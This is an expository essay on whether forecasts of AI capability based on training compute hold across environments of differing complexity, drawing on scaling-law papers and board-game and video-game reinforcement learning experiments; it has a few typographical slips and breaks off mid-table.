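# Whether AI capability forecasts based on training compute hold in environments of differing complexity

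## What it means for a forecast to transfer between environments

A compute-based forecast of AI capability uses the amount of computation that goes into training future AI systems to predict what they will be able to do. During training, computers repeatedly adjust a model's parameters (the numbers inside it) until its output fits a large body of examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses while it works on a task.

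Training compute appeals to forecasters because they can estimate it fairly well and it has grown steadily. Compute for leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. At fivefold a year, compute grows by a factor of about ten million in a decade. If performance follows a known curve as compute grows, forecasters can extend that curve to predict future performance.

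Most of the measurements behind the curve come from text prediction, written tests with an answer key, and self-contained software tasks, but people read the forecast as a claim about AI in general, including work in offices, laboratories and courts, which are different environments. An environment here means everything outside the system that affects whether it succeeds: the task, the tools, the available information, the other people or programs involved, and the way someone judges success. A forecast transfers when a trend fitted in one environment predicts performance in another within the forecast's stated error.

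### From compute to a forecast

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge quantity of text. Its loss is a measure of how badly it does this: the average, over many tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's error or performance as a function of training compute, model size or data. For loss, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual form:

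L(C) = α · C^(−β)

Here C is training compute and L is the reducible loss, the part of the error that better training can remove. Some error always remains, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. Researchers estimate the constants α and β from small training runs and then extend the curve to larger ones. If β were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the reducible loss by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase would cut what was left by another 11%. This part of the forecast is well supported, since the relationship has held over several orders of magnitude of compute.

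Few people care about loss for its own sake, so the forecaster has to get from loss to a score on some test. One common method fits an S-shaped curve between the two. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, compared this route with a direct one at Apple, using 130 experiments on models of up to 17 billion parameters and twelve popular tests. Their direct formula leaves loss out altogether:

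−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers and A and α are constants for each test (this α has nothing to do with the one in the loss formula). They fitted each method on smaller models and predicted the scores of larger ones. Going through loss gave an average relative error of 6 to 7%, while the direct formula missed by about 2%. Krajewski and colleagues blame compounding: a small mistake in the predicted loss becomes a larger one in the predicted score. The larger models had at most 6.7 times the compute of the ones used for fitting, which at fivefold annual growth is about fourteen months of progress.

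*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered, or showed no trend. On one test of common-sense questions, scores followed a clean trend in one research group's experiments but went up and down in another's. The two groups' set-ups differed in model design, question format and the number of answer choices, among other things, so rather small differences can change the shape of a curve.

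I would not be right to treat these papers as flatly opposed, and the Apple paper itself narrows the distance.

Its fits hold only above a minimum scale that differs from test to test, and only for a fixed mixture of training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on general web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance level regardless of compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* gives another reason why loss is a poor guide, which is that it averages over every token and so obscures differences that matter for a particular task. Developers also change models after the main training run, for instance by tuning them to follow instructions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this can shift test scores substantially without changing the compute of the main run.

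The remaining step, from test scores to performance in use, usually has no fitted curve. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model, an influential compute-based forecast, estimated when developers could afford as much computation as a human brain performs, with a median date around 2050. Sarma and colleagues describe the link from that amount of compute to general intelligence as "assumed rather than demonstrated", and call the relationship between general intelligence and measurable quantities, such as loss and test scores, "unclear".

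Economic models need a link between compute and the tasks AI can perform, and their builders tend to be open about how they made it. *GATE* (2025), a simulation by the research group Epoch AI of how automation might affect growth, converts effective compute (FLOP adjusted for better algorithms) into the share of work tasks that AI can perform. Epoch AI lists among the model's limitations that its space of tasks is simple and static, and that it leaves out how a task's characteristics affect how easy it is to automate. This simplification may turn out to be right, but it omits the characteristics that change when a forecast moves from one environment to another.

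### Capability as a relation

Performance depends on both the system and its environment, so we can write it as V(system, environment). The same model might have V = 0.9 on a bar exam and V = 0.3 in a law office, and neither figure is its "real" capability. The claim "this model is capable of legal work" is incomplete without a specified environment.

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gives this idea a precise form. In each round, an agent sends an action to an environment, which returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many land heads. Always guessing one head is the best policy if the coins are fair, but with biased coins it may lose to an agent that keeps count and adapts. The ranking of two agents can therefore depend on the coins.

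V is then the expected sum of all rewards, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. To get one number for the agent, they add up its performance over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The agent is π, each environment is μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, motivates this weighting. An agent that follows the principle should do well on average, so simple environments count for more. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, scores very low by this measure because it only plays chess, which has a small weight.

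The sum can hide a system's failure in a complex environment. In an invented example with two environments, one has a complexity of 3 bits, so a weight of 1/8, and the other has a complexity of 10 bits, so a weight of 1/1,024. System X scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one. System Y scores 0.8 and 1. X's total is 0.1125 and Y's is about 0.101, so X ranks higher even though it fails completely in the complex environment, where Y is perfect. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the general point that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in those at or below 100 bits almost completely determines the score.

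The weights are also a problem, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of a reference machine. Changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for many purposes. But in the Legg-Hutter sum those bits sit in an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". This criticism applies to the averaging across environments and does not affect V(π, μ).

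Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, raise a more fundamental objection to the formalism. They argue that real environments consist of complex systems with three properties. New variables appear in these systems, as when a child learns to swim. The systems are non-ergodic, by which Landgrebe and Smith mean that no amount of observation yields a law; their example is a group of children in a playground. The parts of these systems also behave differently in different contexts. They conclude that no machine can learn to cope with such a world, because a fixed μ with a step-by-step sum of rewards cannot describe it and past data from it are never a representative sample.

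This now looks weak as an argument for impossibility. Landgrebe and Smith inferred that machine learning could not produce a system able to hold real conversations, but ChatGPT, a product of machine learning, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. The formal objection is also weaker than it looks, because *Universal Intelligence* lets the probability of each new signal depend on the entire history so far, which leaves room for an environment that changes its behaviour over time. The point about samples is harder to dismiss. A forecaster never has μ, only records of how systems did in the past. If the setting keeps producing new kinds of situation, those records may be a poor guide, and how poor has to be measured case by case.

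### The case for one general ability

However, models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Researchers study this pattern with factor analysis and related methods, which look for a small number of hidden dimensions behind a table of scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that a single dimension accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores among frontier models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and ten tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, though for only 19 models and five tests, and gives a typical range of 40 to 60% for humans.

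The agreement extends across subjects. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks (standard tests) and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also reports some specialisation, in the form of a second, much smaller dimension of borderline significance that separates models that are good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a single capability score for each model predicts benchmark results well, but warns that one number cannot describe capability fully.

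A defender of compute-based forecasts can make a good case that if more compute raises a general ability, and that ability improves performance in nearly every environment, then it hardly matters where researchers measured the trend.

A correlation between two tests doesn't measure how high the scores are or how fast they rise. If three models score 40, 60 and 80 on an exam and 4, 6 and 8 on a messy office task, the correlation is perfect and one dimension explains everything, yet the office scores are a tenth as high and rise a tenth as fast. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* used standardised scores, which remove each test's average and spread, and a forecast for a new environment needs both. Newer models also tend to beat older ones on most tests at once, which by itself pushes correlations up. The tests also resemble each other, and the 156-model analysis interprets its own result as a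 sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The general factor is therefore good evidence that the better model in one environment will usually be the better model in another, at least among environments that look like benchmarks, but it doesn't show how much better that model will be or what level the scores will start from.

### What makes an environment complex

Some of what makes success harder belongs to the design of the test. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, catalogue the parts of an evaluation, and many of them lie outside the model: the number of steps, the number of exchanges with a user, the tools, the budget for inference, the criteria for a good answer and the person or program that applies them. Add the features of ordinary working life and the list looks roughly like this:

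- Size, or how many possibilities there are. A van driver with five deliveries can make them in 120 different orders; with ten deliveries there are more than 3.6 million.
- Length. If each step goes right 99% of the time and nobody can repair a mistake, a ten-step job succeeds 90% of the time and a hundred-step job 37%.
- Hidden information. A card player cannot see the other hands.
- Other agents. A seller who hears a low offer may bluff, or walk out.
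- Change. An accountant learns in March that the tax rules for the year are different.
- Irreversible actions. A typist can undo a keystroke, and a surgeon cannot undo a cut.
- Late feedback. A forester who plants the wrong species may find out twenty years later.
- Unclear goals. A client wants a website that "feels more modern" and cannot say what that means.
- Limited means. A candidate sits an exam without a calculator and gets one attempt.

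Complexity in this sense differs from the length of a description. *Universal Intelligence* gives the example of an environment with an intricate structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. This environment is very complex by Kolmogorov's measure but trivially easy. Only the features that affect success matter for a forecast.

If researchers call an environment complex because AI systems fail in it, then the finding that systems fail in complex environments is true by definition. To avoid this, they have to score complexity from the environment's features before they look at the results. A single complexity score also hides differences, as Υ does. A long but orderly task and a short one with hidden information might get the same score but be hard for different systems. One way to avoid this is to use demand profiles, which rate an environment on many separate demands.

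### Level and slope

With a complexity score D in hand, the question of transfer becomes a statistical one. Let P be the probability that a system succeeds, and C its training compute. The test is to fit

logit P = a + b·log C + c·D + d·(log C × D)

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, log(P / (1 − P)). It equals 0 when P is 50% and has no upper or lower limit, so it can still change by a full unit when P is near 0% or 100%. The constant a is the logit when D = 0 and log C = 0. In a simple environment, where D = 0, each unit of log C adds b to the logit. The coefficient c measures how much complexity raises or lowers the logit at the reference level of compute, where log C = 0. The interaction coefficient d measures how much complexity changes the benefit of compute, so the gain per unit of log C is b + d·D.

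If c and d are both zero, the forecast transfers unchanged. If only c differs from zero, systems do worse (or better) in the complex environment but improve at the same rate, so one good measurement there is enough to correct the forecast. If d differs from zero, the rate of improvement changes and the error grows as compute increases, making the forecast too optimistic if d is negative and too pessimistic if d is positive.

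To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, let log C be the number of tenfold increases over a reference model, with a = 0, b = 1, and D = 1 in the complex setting.

| Training compute, relative to the reference model | Simple setting | Complex setting, level shift only (c = −2, d = 0) | Complex setting, slope change too (c = −2, d = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12% | 12% |
| 100 | 88% | 50% | 27% |
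| 10,000 | 98% | 88% | 50% |

With the level shift alone, the complex setting always needs 100 times as much compute as the simple one to get the same result. If the slope changes too, it needs 10,000 times as much to reach 50% and a million times as much to reach 88%. Both complex columns start at 12%, so a comparison at the reference model alone could not distinguish a level shift from a level shift with a change of slope. Raw percentages can also mislead. Between the second and third rows, the simple setting gains 10 points and the level-shifted one gains 38, although the two gains are equal on the logit scale.

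Krajewski and colleagues found an interaction of this kind in programming problems where a model may make several attempts and needs only one to be correct. Their formula contains a product of log compute and log attempts, just as the formula above contains a product of log C and D, because extra attempts helped models with more training compute by a larger factor on the scale the study used. The number of attempts is a feature of the environment, and it changed the slope.

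Many forecasts use calendar time instead of compute. If compute grows by a steady factor each year, each month adds a fixed amount to log C, although part of any calendar trend comes from improvements in algorithms over the same period. Such forecasts often measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a system succeeds with a stated probability. Suppose that systems today can handle 50-hour tasks in a simple setting and one-hour tasks in a complex one, and that both horizons double every 4 months. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, so the complex setting lags by about 23 months. The lag stays constant as long as both trends continue, so a planner who knows it can add it to the date forecast for the simple setting.

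Now suppthe complex figure doubles every 20 months instead. After two years, the simple figure has doubled six times, to 3,200 hours, while the complex one has reached 2.3 hours, so the gap has grown from 50-fold to about 1,400-fold. Tasks of 50 hours in the complex setting are then more than nine years from today, instead of 23 months. After the first two months, however, the gap would have grown only to about 66-fold, a change that ordinary measurement error could easily account for. To estimate d with any confidence, researchers need results from both settings for models that span a wide range of compute.

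## Games whose size and complexity can be varied

Board games can supply this kind of data with little compute. A researcher can train hundreds of small agents from scratch, enlarge the board while keeping the rules, and measure how much more training compute the same quality of play takes. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) did this with Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped grid, and the first to connect their own two opposite sides with an unbroken chain wins. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 cells. Larger boards have more possible positions and usually lead to longer games. Hex has no luck or hidden information at any board size, which makes it a good test of whether a compute trend holds in a harder environment.

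### Hex on larger boards

Jones trained about 200 agents with a version of AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. Before each move, a search through possible continuations improves on the network's first choice, and the network learns to imitate the improved choice. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the agents at different stages of training and rated the snapshots from some 700 million games.

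The ratings are Elo scores, which chess federations also use. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

An Elo gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins 76% of the time, and a gap of 400 means 91%. The gap is the log-odds (logit) of winning multiplied by about 174, so Elo fits the level-and-slope formula well. Only gaps between ratings matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Jones set it at perfect play, using MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9.

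For each board, Jones took the best Elo that any agent reached with a given amount of compute. The curve starts flat, where agents play no better than at random, then climbs in a straight line against the logarithm of compute and flattens again at perfect play. On the climb the fit is

Elo = 510 · log₁₀(C) − 430 · (board size) − 4,400

Ten times the compute adds about 510 Elo, enough to beat the weaker agent about 95% of the time. Each step up in board size lowers an agent's rating by 430 Elo. Making up that loss takes 430/510, or 0.84, orders of magnitude more compute, which is a factor of about 7. The largest board is six steps up from the smallest, so perfect play on it takes roughly 100,000 times as much compute.

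Jones then fitted the formula to only the smaller boards and predicted the curves for the larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and their error shrank exponentially as more small boards were added to the fit. Each increase in board size lowered the level of the curve by a steady amount but does not seem to have changed its slope.

That result is partly built into the formula, which uses one slope for all boards and so assumes that the interaction coefficient d is zero. Jones describes the climbs as parallel but doesn't give a separate slope for each board. If the slopes had differed much, predictions from small boards would have been far off on large ones, so their accuracy is decent indirect evidence that the slopes are similar.

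The factor of 7 is less certain. Elo ratings are based on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C by a wider margin, which fails completely in games like rock-paper-scissors. As a check, Jones also rated the agents by their games against a single top agent. The curves had the same form but were noisier. Elo rose by 600 for each tenfold increase in compute and fell by 590 for each step in board size, which implies that each step requires nearly 10 times the compute. Over six steps, the two estimates differ by a factor of almost 7. There is also a discrepancy at the bottom of the curve, where Jones reports that the compute needed to beat random play grows 4 times per step, while the fitted constants imply about 2.

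All these curves also use the same amount of inference compute, a search of 64 positions per move. On the 9 × 9 board, a tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a fifteenfold increase in search, so a different search budget would have given different levels of performance.

Jones suggests that this smoothness might be specific to Hex and its simple rules. Later work on other games gives some reason to take that possibility seriously.

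### Other board games

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each turn. They describe each agent by a playing strength γ, defined so that the odds of A beating B are γ_A/γ_B, and find that strength grows as a power of compute:

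γ ∝ C^α

Since Elo is 400 · log₁₀(γ), ten times the compute adds 400α points. The exponent α was 0.55 in both Connect Four and Pentago, a gain of 220 Elo, even though Pentago allows up to 288 moves per turn, about forty times Connect Four's maximum of 7.

Jones's Hex results correspond to an exponent of about 1.3, more than twice what Neumann and Gros found. Neumann and Gros do not know why. The difference could come from the type of game, or from how the networks were scaled, since Jones made them both deeper and wider while Neumann and Gros only made them wider. If the second explanation is right, the exponent depends partly on the scaling method, and a forecaster can apply it to another environment only if networks there are scaled the same way.

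The trend does not hold in some games. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that agents for Checkers and for Oware, a game of capturing seeds, improved steadily with network size up to a point and then got worse. Oware agents with different training settings reached higher scores, so the agents still had room to improve.

The proposed cause is the games' rules. In Connect Four the board fills up, so the number of possible positions grows as the game goes on, and any particular late position is rare. In Checkers and Oware players remove pieces until hardly any are left, so many different games end in the same few positions, which appear very often in the training data. The largest Oware networks predicted the outcomes of these endings better than smaller networks did, but were worse on openings, where games are decided. During training, the largest network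 first improved on early positions and later lost some of that skill.

Neumann and Gros call this a likely explanation, but they also report that removing the late turns from the training data did not fix the problem, which doesn't quite fit that explanation. The reversal itself is clear enough. Checkers is not obviously more complex than Pentago, so a forecaster with a complexity score for each game would have had no warning of it.

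### Measuring progress without an opponent

Most environments have no opponent and return a score, which can rise unevenly. In StarPilot, a simple space shooter, an agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for finishing the level. Reaching 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but going on to 15 or 20 takes little more. The average score therefore rises in jumps as compute grows, even if the agent's skill improves smoothly.

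Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, replaced the score with what they call intrinsic performance: the minimum compute needed to train any model in a given family to the same average score. Suppose the cheapest way to reach 15 points in StarPilot takes 10^15 FLOP. Then every agent that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 10^15, however much compute went into it. With this measure, training curves follow a regular law:

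I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

I is intrinsic performance, N the number of parameters in the model, and E the number of steps it has taken in the environment. The other symbols are constants fitted for each environment. A small model limits performance through the first term and too little experience limits it through the second.

The best achievable performance rises in step with compute by definition, so the law cannot predict a score that no agent has yet reached, though a developer can use it to decide how to divide compute between a larger model and more practice. The exponent e that Hilton and colleagues compare between environments therefore describes model size. The best number of parameters grows as C^e, where C is compute. They found that e was between about 0.40 and 0.65 for three small video games including StarPilot, around 0.76 for a one-against-one version of the strategy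 game Dota 2, and between 0.66 and 0.80 for labelling handwritten digits. Careful measurements for language models give about 0.50. Hilton and colleagues don't rule out that e would be 0.5 everywhere if measured well enough.

The coefficients differ far more than the exponents. Dota 2 and the simplest version of the digit task have similar exponents, but a model of the same size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2.

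One of the video games, CoinRun, allows a direct test of level and slope, because the agent either gets the coin at the end of the level or doesn't. The odds of success rose as a power of compute in both the easy and the hard mode. The paper's appendix gives exponents of 0.48 for easy and 0.40 for hard (the main text swaps them). With the appendix's exponents, ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about 3.0 in easy mode and 2.5 in hard mode. An agent in hard mode needs about 26 times as much compute as one in easy mode to succeed twice for every failure, and about 63 times as much to succeed twenty times for every failure. The shift in level is large, and the growth in this gap suggests that the slope is also slightly lower in hard mode, but that growth rests on three runs per setting and may be noise.

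### Longer horizons

Older forecasts depended heavily on the length of tasks. Cotra's Biological Anchors model included an effective horizon length, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. A system that predicts text can be judged on the next token, while one that runs a company might take months to judge. The model multiplied training compute by this length, and the median requirement ranged from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP depending on the length assumed. If compute grows fivefold each year, it takes ten years to get from the low end of that range to the high end.

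Hilton and colleagues tested the multiplication with the digit task. At each step the agent sees a random digit, names it, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. Its answer has no effect on the next digit. They then changed the learning algorithm so that it credited each answer with the rewards for later digits as well, over a horizon h that they varied from 1 to 256 steps. Later rewards have nothing to do with the current answer and only add noise, and a longer horizon adds more of it. Averaging out twice the noise takes about twice as many samples. The number of samples needed should therefore be

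samples = A + B · h

where A is what the task takes with immediate feedback and B is the extra cost per step of horizon. With invented values of 1,000,000 for A and 10,000 for B, going from a horizon of 1 to a horizon of 100 only doubles the samples, from about 1 million to 2 million. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 multiplies them almost by ten, from 101 million to about 1 billion.

The results followed this pattern when Hilton and colleagues counted the samples needed for 99% accuracy, though less closely for short horizons and large models. A longer horizon mostly changed the coefficient, raising the compute that a model of a given size needed by a roughly constant factor. However, the exponent for the best model size fell from 0.80 to 0.66 as the horizon grew, which they attribute to large models not having trained long enough at the longer horizons.

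This gives some support to Cotra's multiplier. A companion post, *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, interprets it the same way but adds that it could move a forecast in either direction. The multiplication holds only when B · h is much larger than A. For shorter horizons it overstates how much training is needed, and Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether realistic tasks ever have long enough horizons for it to hold.

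The experiment is also very different from a long job such as running a company. The digit task itself never became longer, since only the algorithm's calculations changed. An agent doing a long job has to explore, recover from mistakes and deal with the effects of its earlier actions, and the digit task involves none of this.

A more practical objection to the multiplier is that a developer can do most of the training on short tasks, where feedback is quick and takes little compute, and add a small amount of practice on long ones. Language models get most of their training this way, from next-token prediction. The horizon that determines total compute is then the average over all of training, which can be short even when the finished system does long jobs. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* puts the gap between balancing a pole and running a company at up to eight orders of magnitude,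 which looks prohibitive only if the developer has to train on the long task from the start. The digit experiment doesn't test this objection, because each agent learned a single task from scratch.

The larger error in Cotra's model was that it underestimated growth in effective compute, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports. According to a passage quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, most of this error came from algorithmic progress, which ran at about 200% a year instead of the assumed 30%. The 30% came mainly from one study of an image-recognition task that was already easy, and measured progress on hard tasks can be ten times as fast. So the forecast was too pessimistic partly because it used a rate from one environment that did not hold in another.

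### Predictions at 10 and 100 times the compute

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, also tested its predictions on larger runs, whereas most of the studies above only fitted curves to existing data. The experiments used Starpilot, the shooter described above, and Craftax, a survival game in which agents gather resources, fight and descend through dungeon levels. Both games generate new levels automatically, so an agent cannot memorise them.

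To handle the uneven scores, they turned each game into a tournament. Every agent played the same 1,024 reserved levels, and in each pair of agents, the one with the higher score on a level won it. They computed Elo scores from the win rates, with a randomly acting agent set at zero. They then fitted a straight line to the best Elo scores at budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP and extended it to 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP.

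| | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Elo gained per tenfold compute (fitted) | 241 | 224 |
| Predicted and actual Elo at 10 times the compute | 1,152 and 1,111 | 2,043 and 2,088 |
| Predicted and actual Elo at 100 times the compute | 1,393 and 1,312 | 2,267 and 2,186 |

One prediction at 10 times the compute was about 40 Elo too high, and the other was about 40 Elo too low. At 100 times, both were about 80 Elo too high, an error of 11 percentage points in win rate. At the fitted slopes, 80 Elo corresponds to slightly more than a doubling of compute, or about half a year of growth at fivefold per year, which is good accuracy for a prediction that far out.

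Two errors of the same size and sign could also mean that the lines are starting to bend. For agents of the size the fitted laws recommended, the last tenfold increase in compute raised Elo by about 210 in Starpilot and only 123 in Craftax, little more than half of what the slope implied. Zheng and colleagues trained only one configuration per game at the largest budget, so poor training settings might explain the shortfall equally well.

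The average score was a much worse basis for prediction. In Starpilot, a straight line fitted the scores but extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax it did not fit. This matters for forecasts outside games, where people usually want to know the equivalent of the score, such as profit or the number of patients cured, rather than a ranking of AI systems.

The largest Craftax agent reached 54.0% of the maximum score, up from 20.6% for the best earlier published result. It used an ordinary learning algorithm but trained on 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the earlier agent. A forecast that Craftax was too complex for such methods, based on the earlier result, would have been badly wrong.

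### A reversal in Craftax

At small compute budgets in Craftax, a larger model beat a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10^14, and beat it again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to how agents leave the first level. On most levels, an agent must defeat eight enemies before the way down opens, but on the first level it is always open, so fighting is optional. Agents first learned to fight, which is easier to learn than finding a path through the rock that surrounds the entrance. Later they learned to go straight to the dungeon, which earns more reward, and stopped fighting.

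An agent that swaps one skill for another needs no extra capacity. The smaller model could reuse the capacity it had, and because it used less compute per step, it got more experience of the game for the same total compute. The success rates for individual achievements fit this explanation, since fighting improved up to 10^14 FLOP, and at 3 × 10^14 FLOP agents began to enter the dungeon and avoid battles. But Zheng and colleagues call the explanation a conjecture. Locking the first door and training again would test it directly.

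They connect the episode to ray interference, a problem that *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) described and named. It needs two conditions. The agent's skills must share parts of one network so that improving one skill degrades another. The agent must also learn from its own behaviour, so that a skill it rarely performs well produces few useful examples.

In the simplest case, the agent has two skills, each with a success rate J. The learning signal for each skill is proportional to J · (1 − J). In supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the right answers, it would be proportional to 1 − J. At a success rate of 1%, these values are 0.0099 and 0.99, so an agent that learns from its own behaviour gets a hundredth of the signal. If one skill starts slightly ahead, its progress pushes the other's success rate towards zero, and by the time the agent has mastered the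 first skill, it has almost nothing from which to learn the second. Performance then stays on a plateau until the second skill slowly recovers. With eight competing skills, each plateau took exponentially longer to overcome than the one before.

During a plateau in performance, an agent that has reached its limit looks the same as one that is about to improve. Forecasts will be too low if the curve is fitted during the plateau and too high if it is fitted just before.

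This is why Zheng and colleagues doubt that scaling laws exist for arbitrary environments. The shape of the curve in Craftax depended on how the rules and rewards lined up with the order in which agents learn, and a designer can arrange rules and rewards in endless ways. The Checkers and Oware results also give reason for doubt, though through a different mechanism.

The evidence does not show that such environments are common. Zheng and colleagues used one learning algorithm, the reversal covered a narrow range of compute, and the wider trend in Craftax held despite it. However, their successful performance fits started at 10^15 FLOP, above the reversal, and they excluded the 10^14 budget when fitting training settings for Craftax because it broke the pattern. Someone who had only enough compute for the smallest runs would have drawn the wrong conclusion about model size.

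### What similar Elo slopes mean

The slopes of 241 and 224 are close enough to have some predictive value for Elo. A forecaster who applied the Starpilot slope to the fitted Craftax level at 10^17 FLOP would have predicted 2,060 Elo at 10^18, close to the actual 2,088. The similar slopes don't necessarily mean that compute produces about the same improvement in a simple shooter as in a much richer survival game.

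But each rating compares agents only with other agents in the same game. A slope of 241 means that an agent beats a rival with a tenth of its compute on 80% of levels. In the Starpilot and Craftax tournaments, the size of a win does not affect the ratings. Suppose the better agent wins 80% of levels in two games, typically scoring 101 against 100 in one and 20 against 10 in the other. The Elo gap is the same in both, even though its score is only 1% higher in the first game and twice as high in the second.

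Adding chance to a game also lowers the slope, without making any agent less skilled. If a coin toss decided half the levels in a game, even a much stronger agent would beat a weak one only 75% of the time, a gap of 191 Elo. The steep slope in Hex may partly reflect its lack of chance, though Connect Four and Pentago also involve no chance, and their slope is 220.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Elo is relative to a closed league and has no direct meaning in terms of the task. Comparing environments requires a fixed target that means the same thing in both, such as perfect play on two Hex boards or a 95% chance of getting the coin in both modes of CoinRun. Reaching these targets took 7 to 10 times as much compute for each step up in Hex board size, and roughly 26 to 63 times as much in CoinRun's hard mode as in its easy mode.

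### From game agents to general models

All of these agents learned from scratch in the environment where researchers later tested them. In Hex, the formula from small boards also worked on large ones, but Jones trained new agents for each board. A general model, by contrast, learns mostly from text, and people then use it in a new setting such as a hospital or an accounts department. Because none of its training compute goes into that setting, the exponents from games do not apply to it directly.

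*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between giving an agent more practice at the same task, more tasks under the same rules, and environments whose rules differ. It argues that the first two build competence within one world and are no substitute for the third. This is a position paper and doesn't measure the effect, but its distinction describes well the gap between a larger Hex board, which is a harder problem under the same rules, and a hospital, where the rules are different.

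Training from scratch also makes agents look worse than general models would. Hilton and colleagues estimated that even an infinitely large network would need about 10,000 times as much experience of StarPilot as a person to reach the same score. Much of that experience goes into learning to recognise basic shapes, which people can already do. In Dota 2, where the agent receives structured information instead of raw images, the factor was 100 to 1,000. They expect this factor to be smaller for models that have already learned useful representations elsewhere. Prior knowledge might therefore shrink the large level difference seen in these experiments, and the reduction might vary between environments.

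Still, researchers can use games to settle some questions that would be hard to study elsewhere. Greater complexity in a game can multiply the compute required while leaving the slope of a trend roughly unchanged, which undermines the claim that trends must flatten as environments get harder. Trends also reverse in some games, so smooth trends are not universal. These results have little bearing on work with unclear goals or late feedback, because every game here is scored automatically and can be restarted immediately.

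Reinforcement learning is now also a standard stage in training language models, but forecasts there have been tested over a shorter range. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) extrapolates from the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a run to 16,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that predictions are reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but more variable in coding and planning.

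## Language-model benchmarks predicted from training compute

A language model trains mostly on general text, so a forecaster has to connect its training compute to tests that played little part in the training, such as those in chemistry or programming. Most forecasters do this in two steps. They use compute to predict an intermediate quantity that changes smoothly, such as the model's loss, its Elo score or a general capability score. Then they fit an S-shaped curve that converts this quantity into the share of questions the model gets right.

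### How a smooth trend produces a sudden rise

When the intermediate quantity is loss, the first step is the familiar scaling law with an added constant, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) writes as

L = α · C^(−β) + γ

where γ is the error that no amount of training removes. L is often the loss on the test's own questions, which measures how little probability the model gives to the right answers. The second step is a sigmoid, or S-curve:

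accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(k · (L − M)))

M is the loss at which a model answers half the questions correctly, and k sets the steepness of the curve, which is a straight line on the logit scale.

In an invented example, a test has M = 1.1 and k = 8, and the loss of a series of models falls by 20% with every tenfold increase in compute (so γ = 0).

| Training compute, relative to the smallest model | Loss | Accuracy |
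|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.1% |
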